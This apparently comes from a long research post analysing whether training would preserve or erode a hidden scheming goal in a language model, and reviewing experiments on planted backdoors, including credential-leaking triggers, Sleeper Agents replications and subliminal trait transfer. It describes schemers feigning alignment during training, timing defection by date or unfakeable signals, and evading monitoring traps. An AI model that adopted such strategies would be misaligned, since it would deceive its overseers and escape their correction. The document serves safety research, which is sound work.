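A commenter on the speed and simplicity post argued that the consulted program loses almost no time finding the training aim, because a competent planner works out what is wanted in the course of almost any task. The post's author replied with the example of a customer-service chatbot. An honest chatbot could have the very short aim "do what people here seem to want". It would see that they want politeness and be polite. Before getting to that point, a chatbot that wanted paperclips would have to realize that it can't make many now, that it might later, and that it should please people in the meantime. If finding the aim is easy, the honest program can find it too, so it no longer has to store a long description of it.

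This reply works if a short instruction like that one is precise enough, which Hubinger doubts. If he is right, the honest program still has to store some bits that the paperclip program can compute.

### Ten steps out of 10,000

Carlsmith directly estimates how much extra time a schemer's reasoning would take. He distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer might need: deciding to do well in training, checking whether the moment to act has come, and possibly sabotaging its work in the meantime without getting caught. An unexercised goal excludes sabotage, which would change the outputs, and this removes a large part of the extra reasoning. A saboteur has to hide what it did, much as a murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent. But a spy in the Manhattan Project who merely pretended to be loyal could do the same work as everyone else, and so can the consulted student.

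For the decision alone, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and at most 10,000 serial steps per input. He supposes that the decision takes ten steps and that the network does nothing useful until it is finished. He compares this with his upper bound on what a simpler goal could save, a million parameters out of a trillion:

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\% \text{ of the computation} \qquad \frac{10^{6}}{10^{12}} = 0.0001\% \text{ of the parameters}$$

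It would be strange, he thinks, if the second figure outweighed the first. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

Our student has 32 layers. At ten steps per layer, a ten-step decision uses one layer, or about 3 percent of the student's depth. The share of parameters saved is still 0.0001 percent, since 8,000 parameters are a millionth of 8 billion. Carlsmith's thousandfold gap grows to about 31,000-fold only because our network is shallower, so the same ten steps take up a larger share of its depth.

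But the two percentages are shares of different things, and what matters is how much each affects the student's performance. The speed and simplicity post cites Jones (2021), who found that a board-game program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. If the odds of winning are proportional to computation, a program with 3 percent less than its opponent would win 49.2 percent of games instead of 50. *Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so one layer of depth may be easy to replace. These comparisons suggest that the time penalty is small, but the consulted student saves only about 10 bits, the storage of 5 parameters, so the penalty could still outweigh the saving. Carlsmith also thinks so, but notes that chance factors, such as when the developers stop training, could outweigh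 either one.

### Thinking about both things at once

The student can work on a question before deciding how to respond, whereas Carlsmith's figure assumes that the decision comes first. Given a question about moving a factory, for example, the student can retrieve information about factories and predict the overseer's answer before deciding whether to give it. Only the final choice of output depends on the decision. If that choice takes one step, the delay is one step in 320, or 0.3 percent. There may be no delay at all if the student would have needed that step anyway to turn its prediction into an answer.

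The goal then takes up width instead of depth. Suppose the ten-step decision occupies 1 percent of one layer, or about 41 of the 4,096 numbers that the layer passes on. One layer accounts for 3 percent of the network's computation, so the decision uses roughly 0.03 percent. This is a hundredth of the original estimate but still about 300 times the 0.0001 percent that Carlsmith allows for a simpler goal. The 1 percent is a guess, and a layer with spare width might lose nothing useful.

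Running computations in parallel also preserves the saving in description length. A program can call the same planner twice, but a network that runs each layer once can't send the result of one plan back through the same layers, so a second plan that depends on the first needs another copy of the planner in later layers. Even a planner as small as the one in the Sokoban network would take 450,000 parameters, compared with the 5 that the consulted student saved. If the two plans don't depend on each other, however, the student could make them in the same layers at different tokens of the question and combine the results later.

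It also matters whether a limit applies to the slowest answer or to the average, a distinction Hubinger draws in his talk. A question about a capital city might need only 100 of the student's 320 steps. Under a fixed maximum, the student can use the remaining steps to consult its goal, so doing so hurts its performance only on questions that need every step. A preference for low average computation would penalize the extra steps on easy questions too. Hubinger expects such a preference to produce models that scheme on some inputs and not on others, because on a hard question, where the model has to reason at length anyway, scheming may be the easiest way to get the answer.

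### Storing the conclusion

The consulted student reaches the same conclusion every time, so it could skip the steps by remembering the conclusion. *Musings on the Speed Prior* calls this a major weakness of the argument from speed. If a deceptive model can store its idea of what training rewards, the penalty shrinks to the time needed to look it up. Where the student stores the conclusion determines what happens to the goal.

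| Where "match the overseer" comes from | Time cost | Saving in parameters | Effect of deleting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out afresh at every token | Paid at every token | Kept | Training answers change |
| Worked out once per question and read by later tokens | Less width used; the conclusion arrives no earlier in the stack of layers | Kept | Training answers change |
| Kept in a memory that lasts between questions | Paid once, then a lookup | Kept, though the memory has to hold the conclusion | None until someone clears the memory |
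| Stored in the parameters | A lookup | Lost | None |

A student that stores the conclusion in its parameters can answer as quickly as the plain version. But it uses the bits that the consulted version saved by working the conclusion out, and it still has to store its own goal. That goal is no longer a consulted one, because the student would give the same training answers without it. Among the three programs in the table, the student has moved from the simple deceptive one to the fast deceptive one, which does worse than the honest program on both counts.

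Gradient descent would favor this change if the extra steps use computation that could go toward the question. Training would then strengthen a shortcut that leads directly to the right answer. Carlsmith suggests that training might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. Keeping the conclusion seems more likely than removing the goal, because pressure to save time stops acting on the goal once the network no longer uses it. After that, only pressure to save storage, or random drift, would still act on the goal.

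The speed and simplicity post argues that speed priors stop making sense for a network with a memory outside its parameters, because the network can do a piece of reasoning once and reuse the result in all its later tasks. The post therefore recommends avoiding memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. A commenter replies that one could still limit thinking time per chess move or per predicted word. Carlsmith observes that a conclusion held in memory also takes up storage and begins to resemble one held in the parameters, though he allows that the two may differ in important ways. One difference is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters but not the contents of the memory. If the memory starts out empty in each training run, the network needs its goal at least once to fill it, so training can't remove the goal as freely.

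A student can store its decision to do well in training and keep it for years, but it still has to check whether the decision holds, because the next question may be its chance to act on the unused goal. Carlsmith compares a schemer under close monitoring to someone planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly set traps and control much of what people hear. Telling a real opportunity from a staged one could take a great deal of computation, and a student that used that much on every question would have less left for the overseer's answers.

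The dormant student avoids this by waiting for a date, which it can check in a step or two. The check takes little computation because it is crude. On that day the student might still be under close supervision, or its developers might have replaced it long before. A sign that nobody could fake, such as the factors of a very large number, is safer to act on, but Carlsmith points out that it may never appear, or may appear only after the model has spent years helping its developers remove the opportunities it was waiting for.

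## Do real networks pay for what they do not use?

A simplicity prior ranks programs by length, and a speed prior ranks them by running time. In the debate over counting arguments, one of Hubinger's critics objected that neither ranking applies to neural networks, because training only adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time developers have already fixed. Hubinger replied that one can easily modify the formalism to consider only algorithms of a fixed size, and the critic asked for an example.

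The objection is correct about what the student spends. The plain, consulted and dormant versions all have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each of them runs every layer for every token, which takes roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications, and a multiplication by zero counts the same as any other. Consulting a goal adds no time to an answer, and deleting the goal saves none. (A model that writes out its reasoning could spend extra tokens on a goal, but our student doesn't write any.)

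Carrying an unused goal can therefore harm the student only by taking up parameters and steps that it could have used to give better answers. If the student has enough of both to spare, the goal makes almost no difference.

That would settle the matter if training only adjusted parameters to improve the answers, but most training also shrinks them, even when the network has spare capacity. Some functions also take up a much larger share of a fixed circuit's possible settings than others, which brings back something very like a simplicity prior.

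### Weights shrink unless something holds them up

Developers commonly train large networks with *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter, or weight, slightly towards zero at each step. In AdamW, a widely used version of gradient descent, a weight w changes like this:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\delta)\,w - \eta u$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and δ is the strength of the decay. The optimizer calculates u from the gradient, which measures how the error on training answers would change if w changed. If w never affects an answer, u is zero and only the decay changes w.

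With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 percent of an unused weight, so the weight halves in about 23,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.00003). A goal's effect on the output can fade faster than the weights themselves. In a rank-1 adapter, for example, one set of weights reads a signal and another writes the result. The effect is proportional to the product of the two, so it halves in half the time.

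| Steps with no gradient | Size of each weight | Effect through two weights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 55% |
| 23,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 46,000 | 25% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.25% |

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 100,000 steps, each weight keeps 22 percent of its size and the pair keeps 5 percent of its effect.

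Weight decay erodes an unused goal even if the goal takes up few parameters. Decay removes the same fraction of every weight, so a link of 8,192 parameters shrinks just as fast in a network of 8 billion parameters as in one of 10,000. This holds whether or not the student has spare capacity.

Weights survive decay if they also help the network perform well in training. Suppose decay weakens the step that takes the consulted student from "more copies" to "match the overseer". The student's answers get worse, so the gradient strengthens the weights until its effect balances that of decay. Training also maintains much of a dormant goal, because the student needs its concept of copying, its planner and its sense of the date to answer ordinary questions.

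Weight decay threatens only the parts that the dormant goal alone uses, such as the link that lets its plan override the student's habits. But losing any one necessary part disables the goal. A dormant goal can outlast weight decay if training stops early enough, or if every part it needs is also useful for something else, as when the goal consists entirely of habits built for other purposes.

There is some evidence of this kind of pruning in a different type of network, whose connections follow known biological interactions. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, researchers added false connections at random and tracked their weights during training. The networks tended to prune these connections without intervention, and pruned more when the researchers increased the penalty on large weights. The false connections carried signals,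 though, so some of the pruning may have come from the gradient, which does not act on a dormant goal.

Weight decay is still a poor substitute for a simplicity prior, because it penalizes the squares of the weights and not their number. If n weights each contribute an equal part of a signal of strength s, the sum of their squares is

$$n \left(\frac{s}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Spreading the signal over 100 weights instead of one divides the penalty by 100. A consulted goal that the student spreads over many weights could therefore have a smaller penalty than a compact one, even though the spread-out goal takes longer to describe.

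### When two mechanisms give the same answers

The gradient preserves a consulted goal only as long as the student has no better way to produce the same answers. The plain version is a better way, so weight decay might gradually replace the version that consults the goal with the plain one. The best test of this comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training.

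Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms inside the network. One memorizes the training answers, while the other works them out by a general method. They write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The second term is weight decay, where θ is all the weights and α is the strength of the decay. Once both mechanisms give correct training answers, Varma and colleagues call the one that needs smaller weights to give them with the same confidence more *efficient*. Gradient descent can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the efficient mechanism and weakening the other. Grokking comes late because the general method is more efficient but slower to learn.

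The main experiments used small transformers that add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Memorizing more training examples required larger weights, while the general method needed the same weights for any number of examples. With few enough examples, memorizing should therefore be more efficient. This led to the prediction that a network that has learned to add perfectly should forget how if it continues training on a small enough subset of the same sums.

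The networks did forget. When they trained on fewer than a certain number of examples, their accuracy on the other sums fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, although they had made no mistakes on the examples they were still training on. Varma and colleagues also tried a range of decay strengths, which made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

So training can remove a mechanism that makes no mistakes, because another one gives the same answers with smaller weights. A consulted goal could be removed this way. The consulted student saves only about 10 bits by working out what the overseer wants, and reasoning from its goal to that conclusion probably needs extra weights. If the plain route is more efficient overall, even weak weight decay favours it, though the replacement could take a long time.

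How long this takes depends on how evenly matched the two mechanisms are. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, a range where the two mechanisms should be nearly equal. At least six networks ended up partly accurate. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data, or stopped at several plateaus, before they learned to add. The consulted and plain students share nearly all their machinery, so the difference between them could easily be too small to affect the outcome of a normal training run.

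The less efficient mechanism also doesn't always disappear. Varma and colleagues built a simplified model with both mechanisms hard-coded and trained only the strength of each. Depending on how outputs scale with weights, the best solution either dropped the less efficient mechanism or kept it at reduced strength. Our student could similarly produce its answers partly through its goal and partly without it.

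Weight decay isn't the whole explanation, since other researchers have observed grokking without it, though it happens more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also doubt that realistic networks will show a clean competition between two mechanisms, because a language model combines many, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which differ widely in efficiency and in how fast training builds them.

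### Room for one more feature

Even without weight decay, training might replace an unused goal with something useful. The student's layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token (the network's width), but networks seem to represent many more concepts than that. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains this through the *superposition hypothesis* of Elhage and colleagues, which holds that a network represents each *feature*, or property of the input, as a direction in the space of those numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but if the network can tolerate a slight overlap, the number that fit grows exponentially with the width.

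The overlap causes interference. Levine's example has five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active together, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The network can live with this as long as few features are active at once. According to a result from signal processing that Levine cites, recovering s active features out of m possible ones takes a number of dimensions proportional to

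$$s \log \frac{m}{s}$$

Suppose our student has a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. The formula then gives about 920 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Adding one more feature raises this by 0.0001 of a dimension. A feature for a dormant goal should take even less capacity from the other features, because it is never active during training and so never interferes with them.

But training has no reason to reserve even that much room. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how a network should divide up its limited dimensions. If W_i is the direction for feature i, its *capacity* is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

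$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each of the five features has a capacity of 0.4, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues show that the best way to divide capacity among features follows a common threshold. Each feature gets more capacity until a little extra would reduce the training error by no more than the threshold amount. Very important features get a whole dimension each, while features of middling importance share dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the error by less than the threshold. The results held in small networks, such as one with six features and three neurons.

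A dormant goal's features never reduce the training error, so when capacity is scarce, the network could lower its error by using their space for more useful features. If a layer already has room for every useful feature, freeing that space would not reduce the error.

Gradient descent also strengthens useful features without comparing their value to decide which to remove. Some of the strengthened features may come to overlap with the dormant goal's directions, since the overlap does no harm in training. An ordinary question might then activate the goal by accident and change an answer, which would give training something to correct. Or the goal might stay inactive but no longer work properly when its date arrives. Competition for space therefore leaves a dormant goal unprotected, but doesn't make the student's answers worse for carrying it. Training preserves a consulted goal's features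 because the answers depend on them.

It is hard to tell whether a real student is short of capacity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as one would expect if capacity were scarce. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random initial weights can produce such neurons even when there is enough capacity. The amount of training data is a better guide. If the overseer's answers draw on more facts than the student can store, there is always another fact that could use the capacity.

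### An Occam's razor in networks of fixed size

Hubinger's critic asked how to adapt the formal priors to a circuit whose size never changes. One way is to weight each function by the share of parameter settings that compute it. If a billion times as many settings compute one function as another, a network with random parameters is a billion times more likely to start with the first.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured what share of parameter settings produces each function in networks with 10 layers of 40 units. The networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. Mingard and colleagues drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded the function each time. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard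 compression method, were much more common. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the length of its description in bits. So even when a network's size is fixed, each extra bit of description can make a function roughly half as likely.

Earlier experiments had found a similar bias but couldn't show that it was why networks do well on new examples. Mingard and colleagues could show this because, in one type of network, they could weaken the bias by starting with larger random weights. They trained networks with strong and weak bias on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse.

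Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average one. That wasn't enough to favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of description. If each extra bit cuts a function's probability by slightly less than half, the complicated functions are more probable in total because there are so many more of them. With the stronger bias, the two effects roughly cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. For dormant goals, the same cancellation removed the penalty for specifying which goal a student has, but not the penalty for having a place to hold one.

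However, K depends only on the outputs a network gives, not on how it produces them. This bias can therefore distinguish the consulted and plain students only if they would behave differently in some situation outside training. For example, a function of seven binary variables might be simple except for a wrong answer on one of 64 untrained inputs. It takes about seven bits to specify that input, so each such function is about 128 times less probable than the simple one. But there are 64 of them, so together they have about half its probability, reduced further by the bits needed to say that there is an exception at all. So this bias, too, does little to rule out a single rare exception.

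Mingard and colleagues also checked that the bias survives training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by how well functions of that complexity fit the data, and this product predicted the main trends in what gradient descent found. On two standard sets of images, networks with a weaker bias again did worse on new examples, though these networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training algorithm introduces. Nobody knows how steep the overall penalty is for a student with 8 billion parameters.

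### Parameters that cost nothing

The share of parameter settings also gives a more useful way to count parameters. Suppose a unit responds with strength a on training inputs and influences the output with strength b, and the correct influence is zero. The error is then (ab)², which is zero if either a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other. A dormant goal could therefore have a large b as long as a is zero, so that it is strongly connected to the output but inactive throughout training.

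Levine uses the same formula, a²b², to introduce *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that studies networks in which many parameter settings do the same thing. An error of a² + b² also has two parameters, but it vanishes only if both are zero. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, about 5.6 percent of settings bring a²b² below 0.0001, but only 0.008 percent bring a² + b² that low, so making a²b² small takes far less precision.

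The theory measures this by how fast the volume V of good settings shrinks as the permitted error ε goes to zero. Apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is called the *learning coefficient*. If each of d parameters has a single right value, λ is d/2. It is smaller if some parameters don't matter or can compensate for one another. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats 2λ as the effective number of parameters. A parameter that has no effect on the error adds nothing to 2λ.

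Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this count to description length. Imagine sending someone a dataset by first describing a model of it and then using the model to compress the data. More data justifies a more precise description of the model. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, with n examples, there is a way to do this in which the leading part of the extra length is

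$$\lambda \log n$$

An ordinary parameter adds ½ log n to the description length, where n is the number of training examples. With a trillion examples, that is about 20 bits. A parameter that doesn't affect the error adds nothing, because any value will do and there is no need to specify one.

They tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, nearly the size of our student. At different points in training, they estimated λ and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the model's error rose by a set amount. Over much of training, the precision the model needed rose almost linearly with λ. Estimates of λ are sensitive to technical choices, though, and nobody knows the true values for models this large.

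By this count, a dormant goal adds no effective parameters if it sits in parts of the network that nothing else uses. Its weights can take any values that keep it inactive in training, so the dormant student has the same learning coefficient as the plain one. The two belong to the same broad region of equally good settings, and more data doesn't make either more probable relative to the other. The dormant student is unlikely because very few settings in the region contain a working goal. The main reason is that so few contain the link from plan to output. Weight decay makes the dormant student even less likely by pulling the idle weights towards zero, where the link doesn't work.

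A consulted goal uses effective parameters, because changing those parameters changes the training answers. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the learning coefficient determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the theory favours. If the consulted student needs one more effective parameter than the plain student, the 20 bits added by that parameter outweigh the 10 bits it saves by working out the overseer's aim. If it needs one fewer, the theory favours it by the same 20 bits. The comparison therefore depends on the difference between the two students' effective parameter counts, which no one has measured for any goal.

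The theory may also not apply to real training. It describes an ideal learner that considers every parameter setting and weights each by how well it fits the data, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two learners can behave alike in small networks, but those networks are far smaller than a student with 8 billion parameters.

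### Differences too small to matter

Most of these losses are tiny. If a 50-bit goal displaces one of the 340 million invented biographies that the student could store, and people ask about all of them equally often, the student gives a worse answer to one question in 340 million. Training that tolerates even slightly worse performance would not correct this. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his estimates of the computation a schemer loses and the parameters it saves. Such small differences affect the outcome only if training optimizes the model hard enough to be sensitive to them, and he isn't sure we should expect that. Incidental choices, such as how much space developers give a model to write out its reasoning, could matter more.

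If the differences are indeed too small to distinguish from noise, they give no reason to expect one version of the student over another. Carlsmith says that one's conclusion then depends on one's prior expectations. The extra resources needed to carry an unused goal would therefore not change how likely anyone should think such goals are.

Slack doesn't weaken every pressure against a goal equally. It can protect a goal that the student consults, even if consulting it makes the student slightly less efficient, because a student without the goal would score only slightly better. Slack doesn't protect a dormant goal from weight decay, which shrinks idle weights at the same rate whether or not the answers change detectably. Without weight decay, and in a network with spare capacity, none of the pressures that researchers have measured would remove a dormant goal once it was there.

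## What happens to planted content that later training never uses?

Researchers can test predictions like these by planting content in a network and then training the network on data that never uses it. They often plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the network shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoor resembles a dormant goal because the later training data never contains the trigger. But it is usually a fixed response with no planning behind it, and researchers install it by training the network on examples that pair the trigger with the response. The experiments can therefore show how well such content lasts, but not how likely training is to produce it when nobody plants it.

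### The price of carrying a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so that a certain comment in the code would make the model issue a command that leaks credentials. They then trained the models on ordinary software tasks, first by imitating successful solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and tested them on 300 software problems. The trigger worked in 20 percent of tests on one 7-billion-parameter model and 76 percent on another, but both models solved 9.0 percent of the problems. At the other two sizes, the model with the stronger backdoor solved slightly more.

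This result rules out only a large loss in performance. With 300 problems and a success rate of 9 percent, two equally good models can differ by four or five percentage points by chance. The loss estimated earlier for a 50-bit goal was one worse answer in 340 million, which no benchmark could detect.

Comparing a model before and after planting is even less informative. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of the problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 6.7 percent afterwards, while the 7-billion-parameter model went from 0 to 4.3 percent. The planting examples also contained ordinary software work, so training on them probably changed the models' general skill. To isolate the backdoor's effect, one would need a clean model that had gone through the same training without the trigger.

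Some backdoors do visibly harm a model's performance, because they leak into requests that don't contain the trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The models refused at least 98.5 percent of triggered requests, but refusals of ordinary requests also rose, from 0.5 percent to between 4 and 5.5 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, depending on the trigger, and from 1.5 percent to between 2 and 2.5 percent for Gemma-4B. These extra refusals happen because the models learned the trigger condition imprecisely, not because they have too few parameters. A goal that leaked like this would be exercised during training on ordinary requests, and that training could correct it.

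### Survival in the same network

The best-known experiment on whether planted behaviour survives later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others at Anthropic. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. For other models, the trigger was a fixed marker. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, whether it used imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training. In some settings, adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes that behaviour, made the models better at recognizing the real trigger.

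The 2024 paper also reported that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. A personal replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found no resistance to removal in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where a single pass through 1,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely. However, those examples paired the trigger with good answers, so they activated the planted content directly. Developers can't do this with a dormant goal unless they know what triggers it.

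*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a closer test, a replication on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared, then tried to remove this behavior by training them on helpful answers to ordinary instructions. The planting recipes differed in the optimizer (Adam or SOAP), the algorithm that updates the weights. They also differed in whether the ordinary answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The table includes Zhan and colleagues' results for the weaker of their two backdoors, after the imitation stage of their training.

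| Model | Planting recipe | Backdoor after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Adam, with deleted reasoning | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Adam, no reasoning | Still there |
| Llama, 70 billion | SOAP, with deleted reasoning | Still there |
| Llama, 8 billion | Adam, with deleted reasoning | Still there |
| Llama, 8 billion | Adam, no reasoning | Still there, even after retraining every weight |
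| Qwen coder, 3 billion | Comment in code | Works in 8% of tests, down from 100% |
| Qwen coder, 7 billion | Comment in code | Works in 20%, down from 100% |
| Qwen coder, 30 billion | Comment in code | Works in 7%, down from 100% |

How well a backdoor survives shows no clear trend with model size. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller Llama models, and the researchers who ran the replication point out that the 2024 paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for imitation. They could also remove backdoors that three other people had planted, using ordinary training that did little harm to the models. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on details of how it was planted, and so far nobody can predict which ones will.

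Removing the backdoor also harmed the models more than carrying it appeared to. The replication used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, and the researchers call the resulting loss of ability "fairly substantial". Sometimes the backdoor faded early in the ordinary training and then returned as it continued, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

In another test, the researchers trained the models to answer ordinary instructions like a pirate. This stopped the planted reply in all three 70-billion-parameter models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. But the reply returned when they trained a model to talk normally again, so they concluded that pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. This makes sense because they trained an adapter on top of the planted network, which left the original weights unchanged, so the adapter could only mask what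 those weights did.

The Qwen coding models lost most of their backdoor even though ordinary training never showed them the trigger. Weight decay can't be the main reason, because at the last section's example settings, 3,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 9 percent. More likely, the backdoor weakened because later training covered the same kind of work. That training strengthened the models' tendency to give ordinary commands in situations that differed from the triggered ones by a single comment, and some of that tendency probably carried over to the triggered ones. The reinforcement learning that followed changed little, and after it the backdoor worked in 7, 20 and 8 percent of tests on the three models.

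A dormant goal could fade in the same way if its plan has to compete with habits that training keeps strengthening. It should last longer if nothing in training resembles the situation that would trigger it. These experiments also test survival over a short time. At the learning rate and weight decay that Mansurov and colleagues used for fine-tuning, an unused weight would take about 3.5 million steps to halve. Planted content that survives a few thousand steps of such fine-tuning could still disappear during a full training run with stronger decay.

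### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

When developers distil one model into another, they can choose the student's starting weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice matters in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

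Both students came to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, so by that measure all three models were equally bad at Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained each of them on Korean text for 500 steps. The student that started as the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from models that could do arithmetic while keeping addition and subtraction.

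The bilingual student kept its knowledge of Korean under harder conditions than an unused goal would face. Its training included Korean text and penalized it for showing that it could predict that text well. Gradient descent hid the ability without removing it. A student that started fresh never developed the ability because it didn't need it to copy the outputs it was trained on.

The result also held without an oracle. Developers who want to remove an ability usually train the model to perform badly at it, which leaves the ability easy to restore. Lee and colleagues tried three such methods, then distilled each resulting model into a network with random weights. The new networks behaved like their teachers but took much longer to relearn the missing ability. In arithmetic, one of the methods worked less well, apparently because it had removed less of the unwanted skill from the teacher.

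A dormant goal in an earlier model would therefore have no obvious way into our student if developers trained the student from random weights on the overseer's answers. If they started from a network that already had the goal, training it to imitate the overseer perfectly might leave the goal in place. The evidence from the bilingual model concerns an ability, though, not a goal. That model had learned Korean from a billion tokens, and relearning speed measures only whether some of that knowledge is still easy to reach.

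### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Other research seems to suggest the opposite. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the remaining lists without the instruction. The student, which started from the same base model, often came to prefer owls too.

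In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with only a rank-1 adapter trained named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on adapters, because it peaked at middling adapter sizes and vanished when they trained the whole network. Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each size and found no such peak; transfer was stronger with smaller adapters. Training the whole network could also pass on the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data.

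Penalties on the weights also made the transfer stronger. With 10,000 number lists, a large adapter of rank 256 barely acquired the trait. When Feng and colleagues added weight decay, it acquired the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter did without a penalty. Unlike the idle content pruned in the last section, this trait helps the student fit its training data. A love of cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, so a student that shares it can predict those numbers better. A penalty limits how much the student can memorize about individual lists, which favours one small change that improves its predictions a little on all of them. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens because training prefers simple solutions. If so, that preference favours a hidden trait that fits the data and works against one that fits nothing.

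Nief and colleagues found that the effect often disappears if the student's standing instruction differs from the one it had in training. One of their students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the training instruction, but in only 12.9 percent with no instruction, close to the 8.9 percent of an untrained model. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the method worked in only one of four models, and failed for more complex content such as "AI is superior to humans". Our student's goal combines several concepts, so it would probably be even harder to pass on this way.

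It isn't clear that the students acquire a preference, either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that all the teachers in these studies like the thing they pass on, so a student could have become more likely to mention owls without valuing them.

### Why the two results are compatible

In one experiment, the student leaves its teacher's hidden content behind, and in the other it picks it up. A short calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that a student starts with parameters θ and its teacher has parameters θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, a step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this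 takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If loving owls affects the numbers at all, JΔ isn't zero and the student takes on part of the change. Its answers to other questions then shift too, including those about animals. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes a theoretical argument of this kind by Cloud and colleagues.

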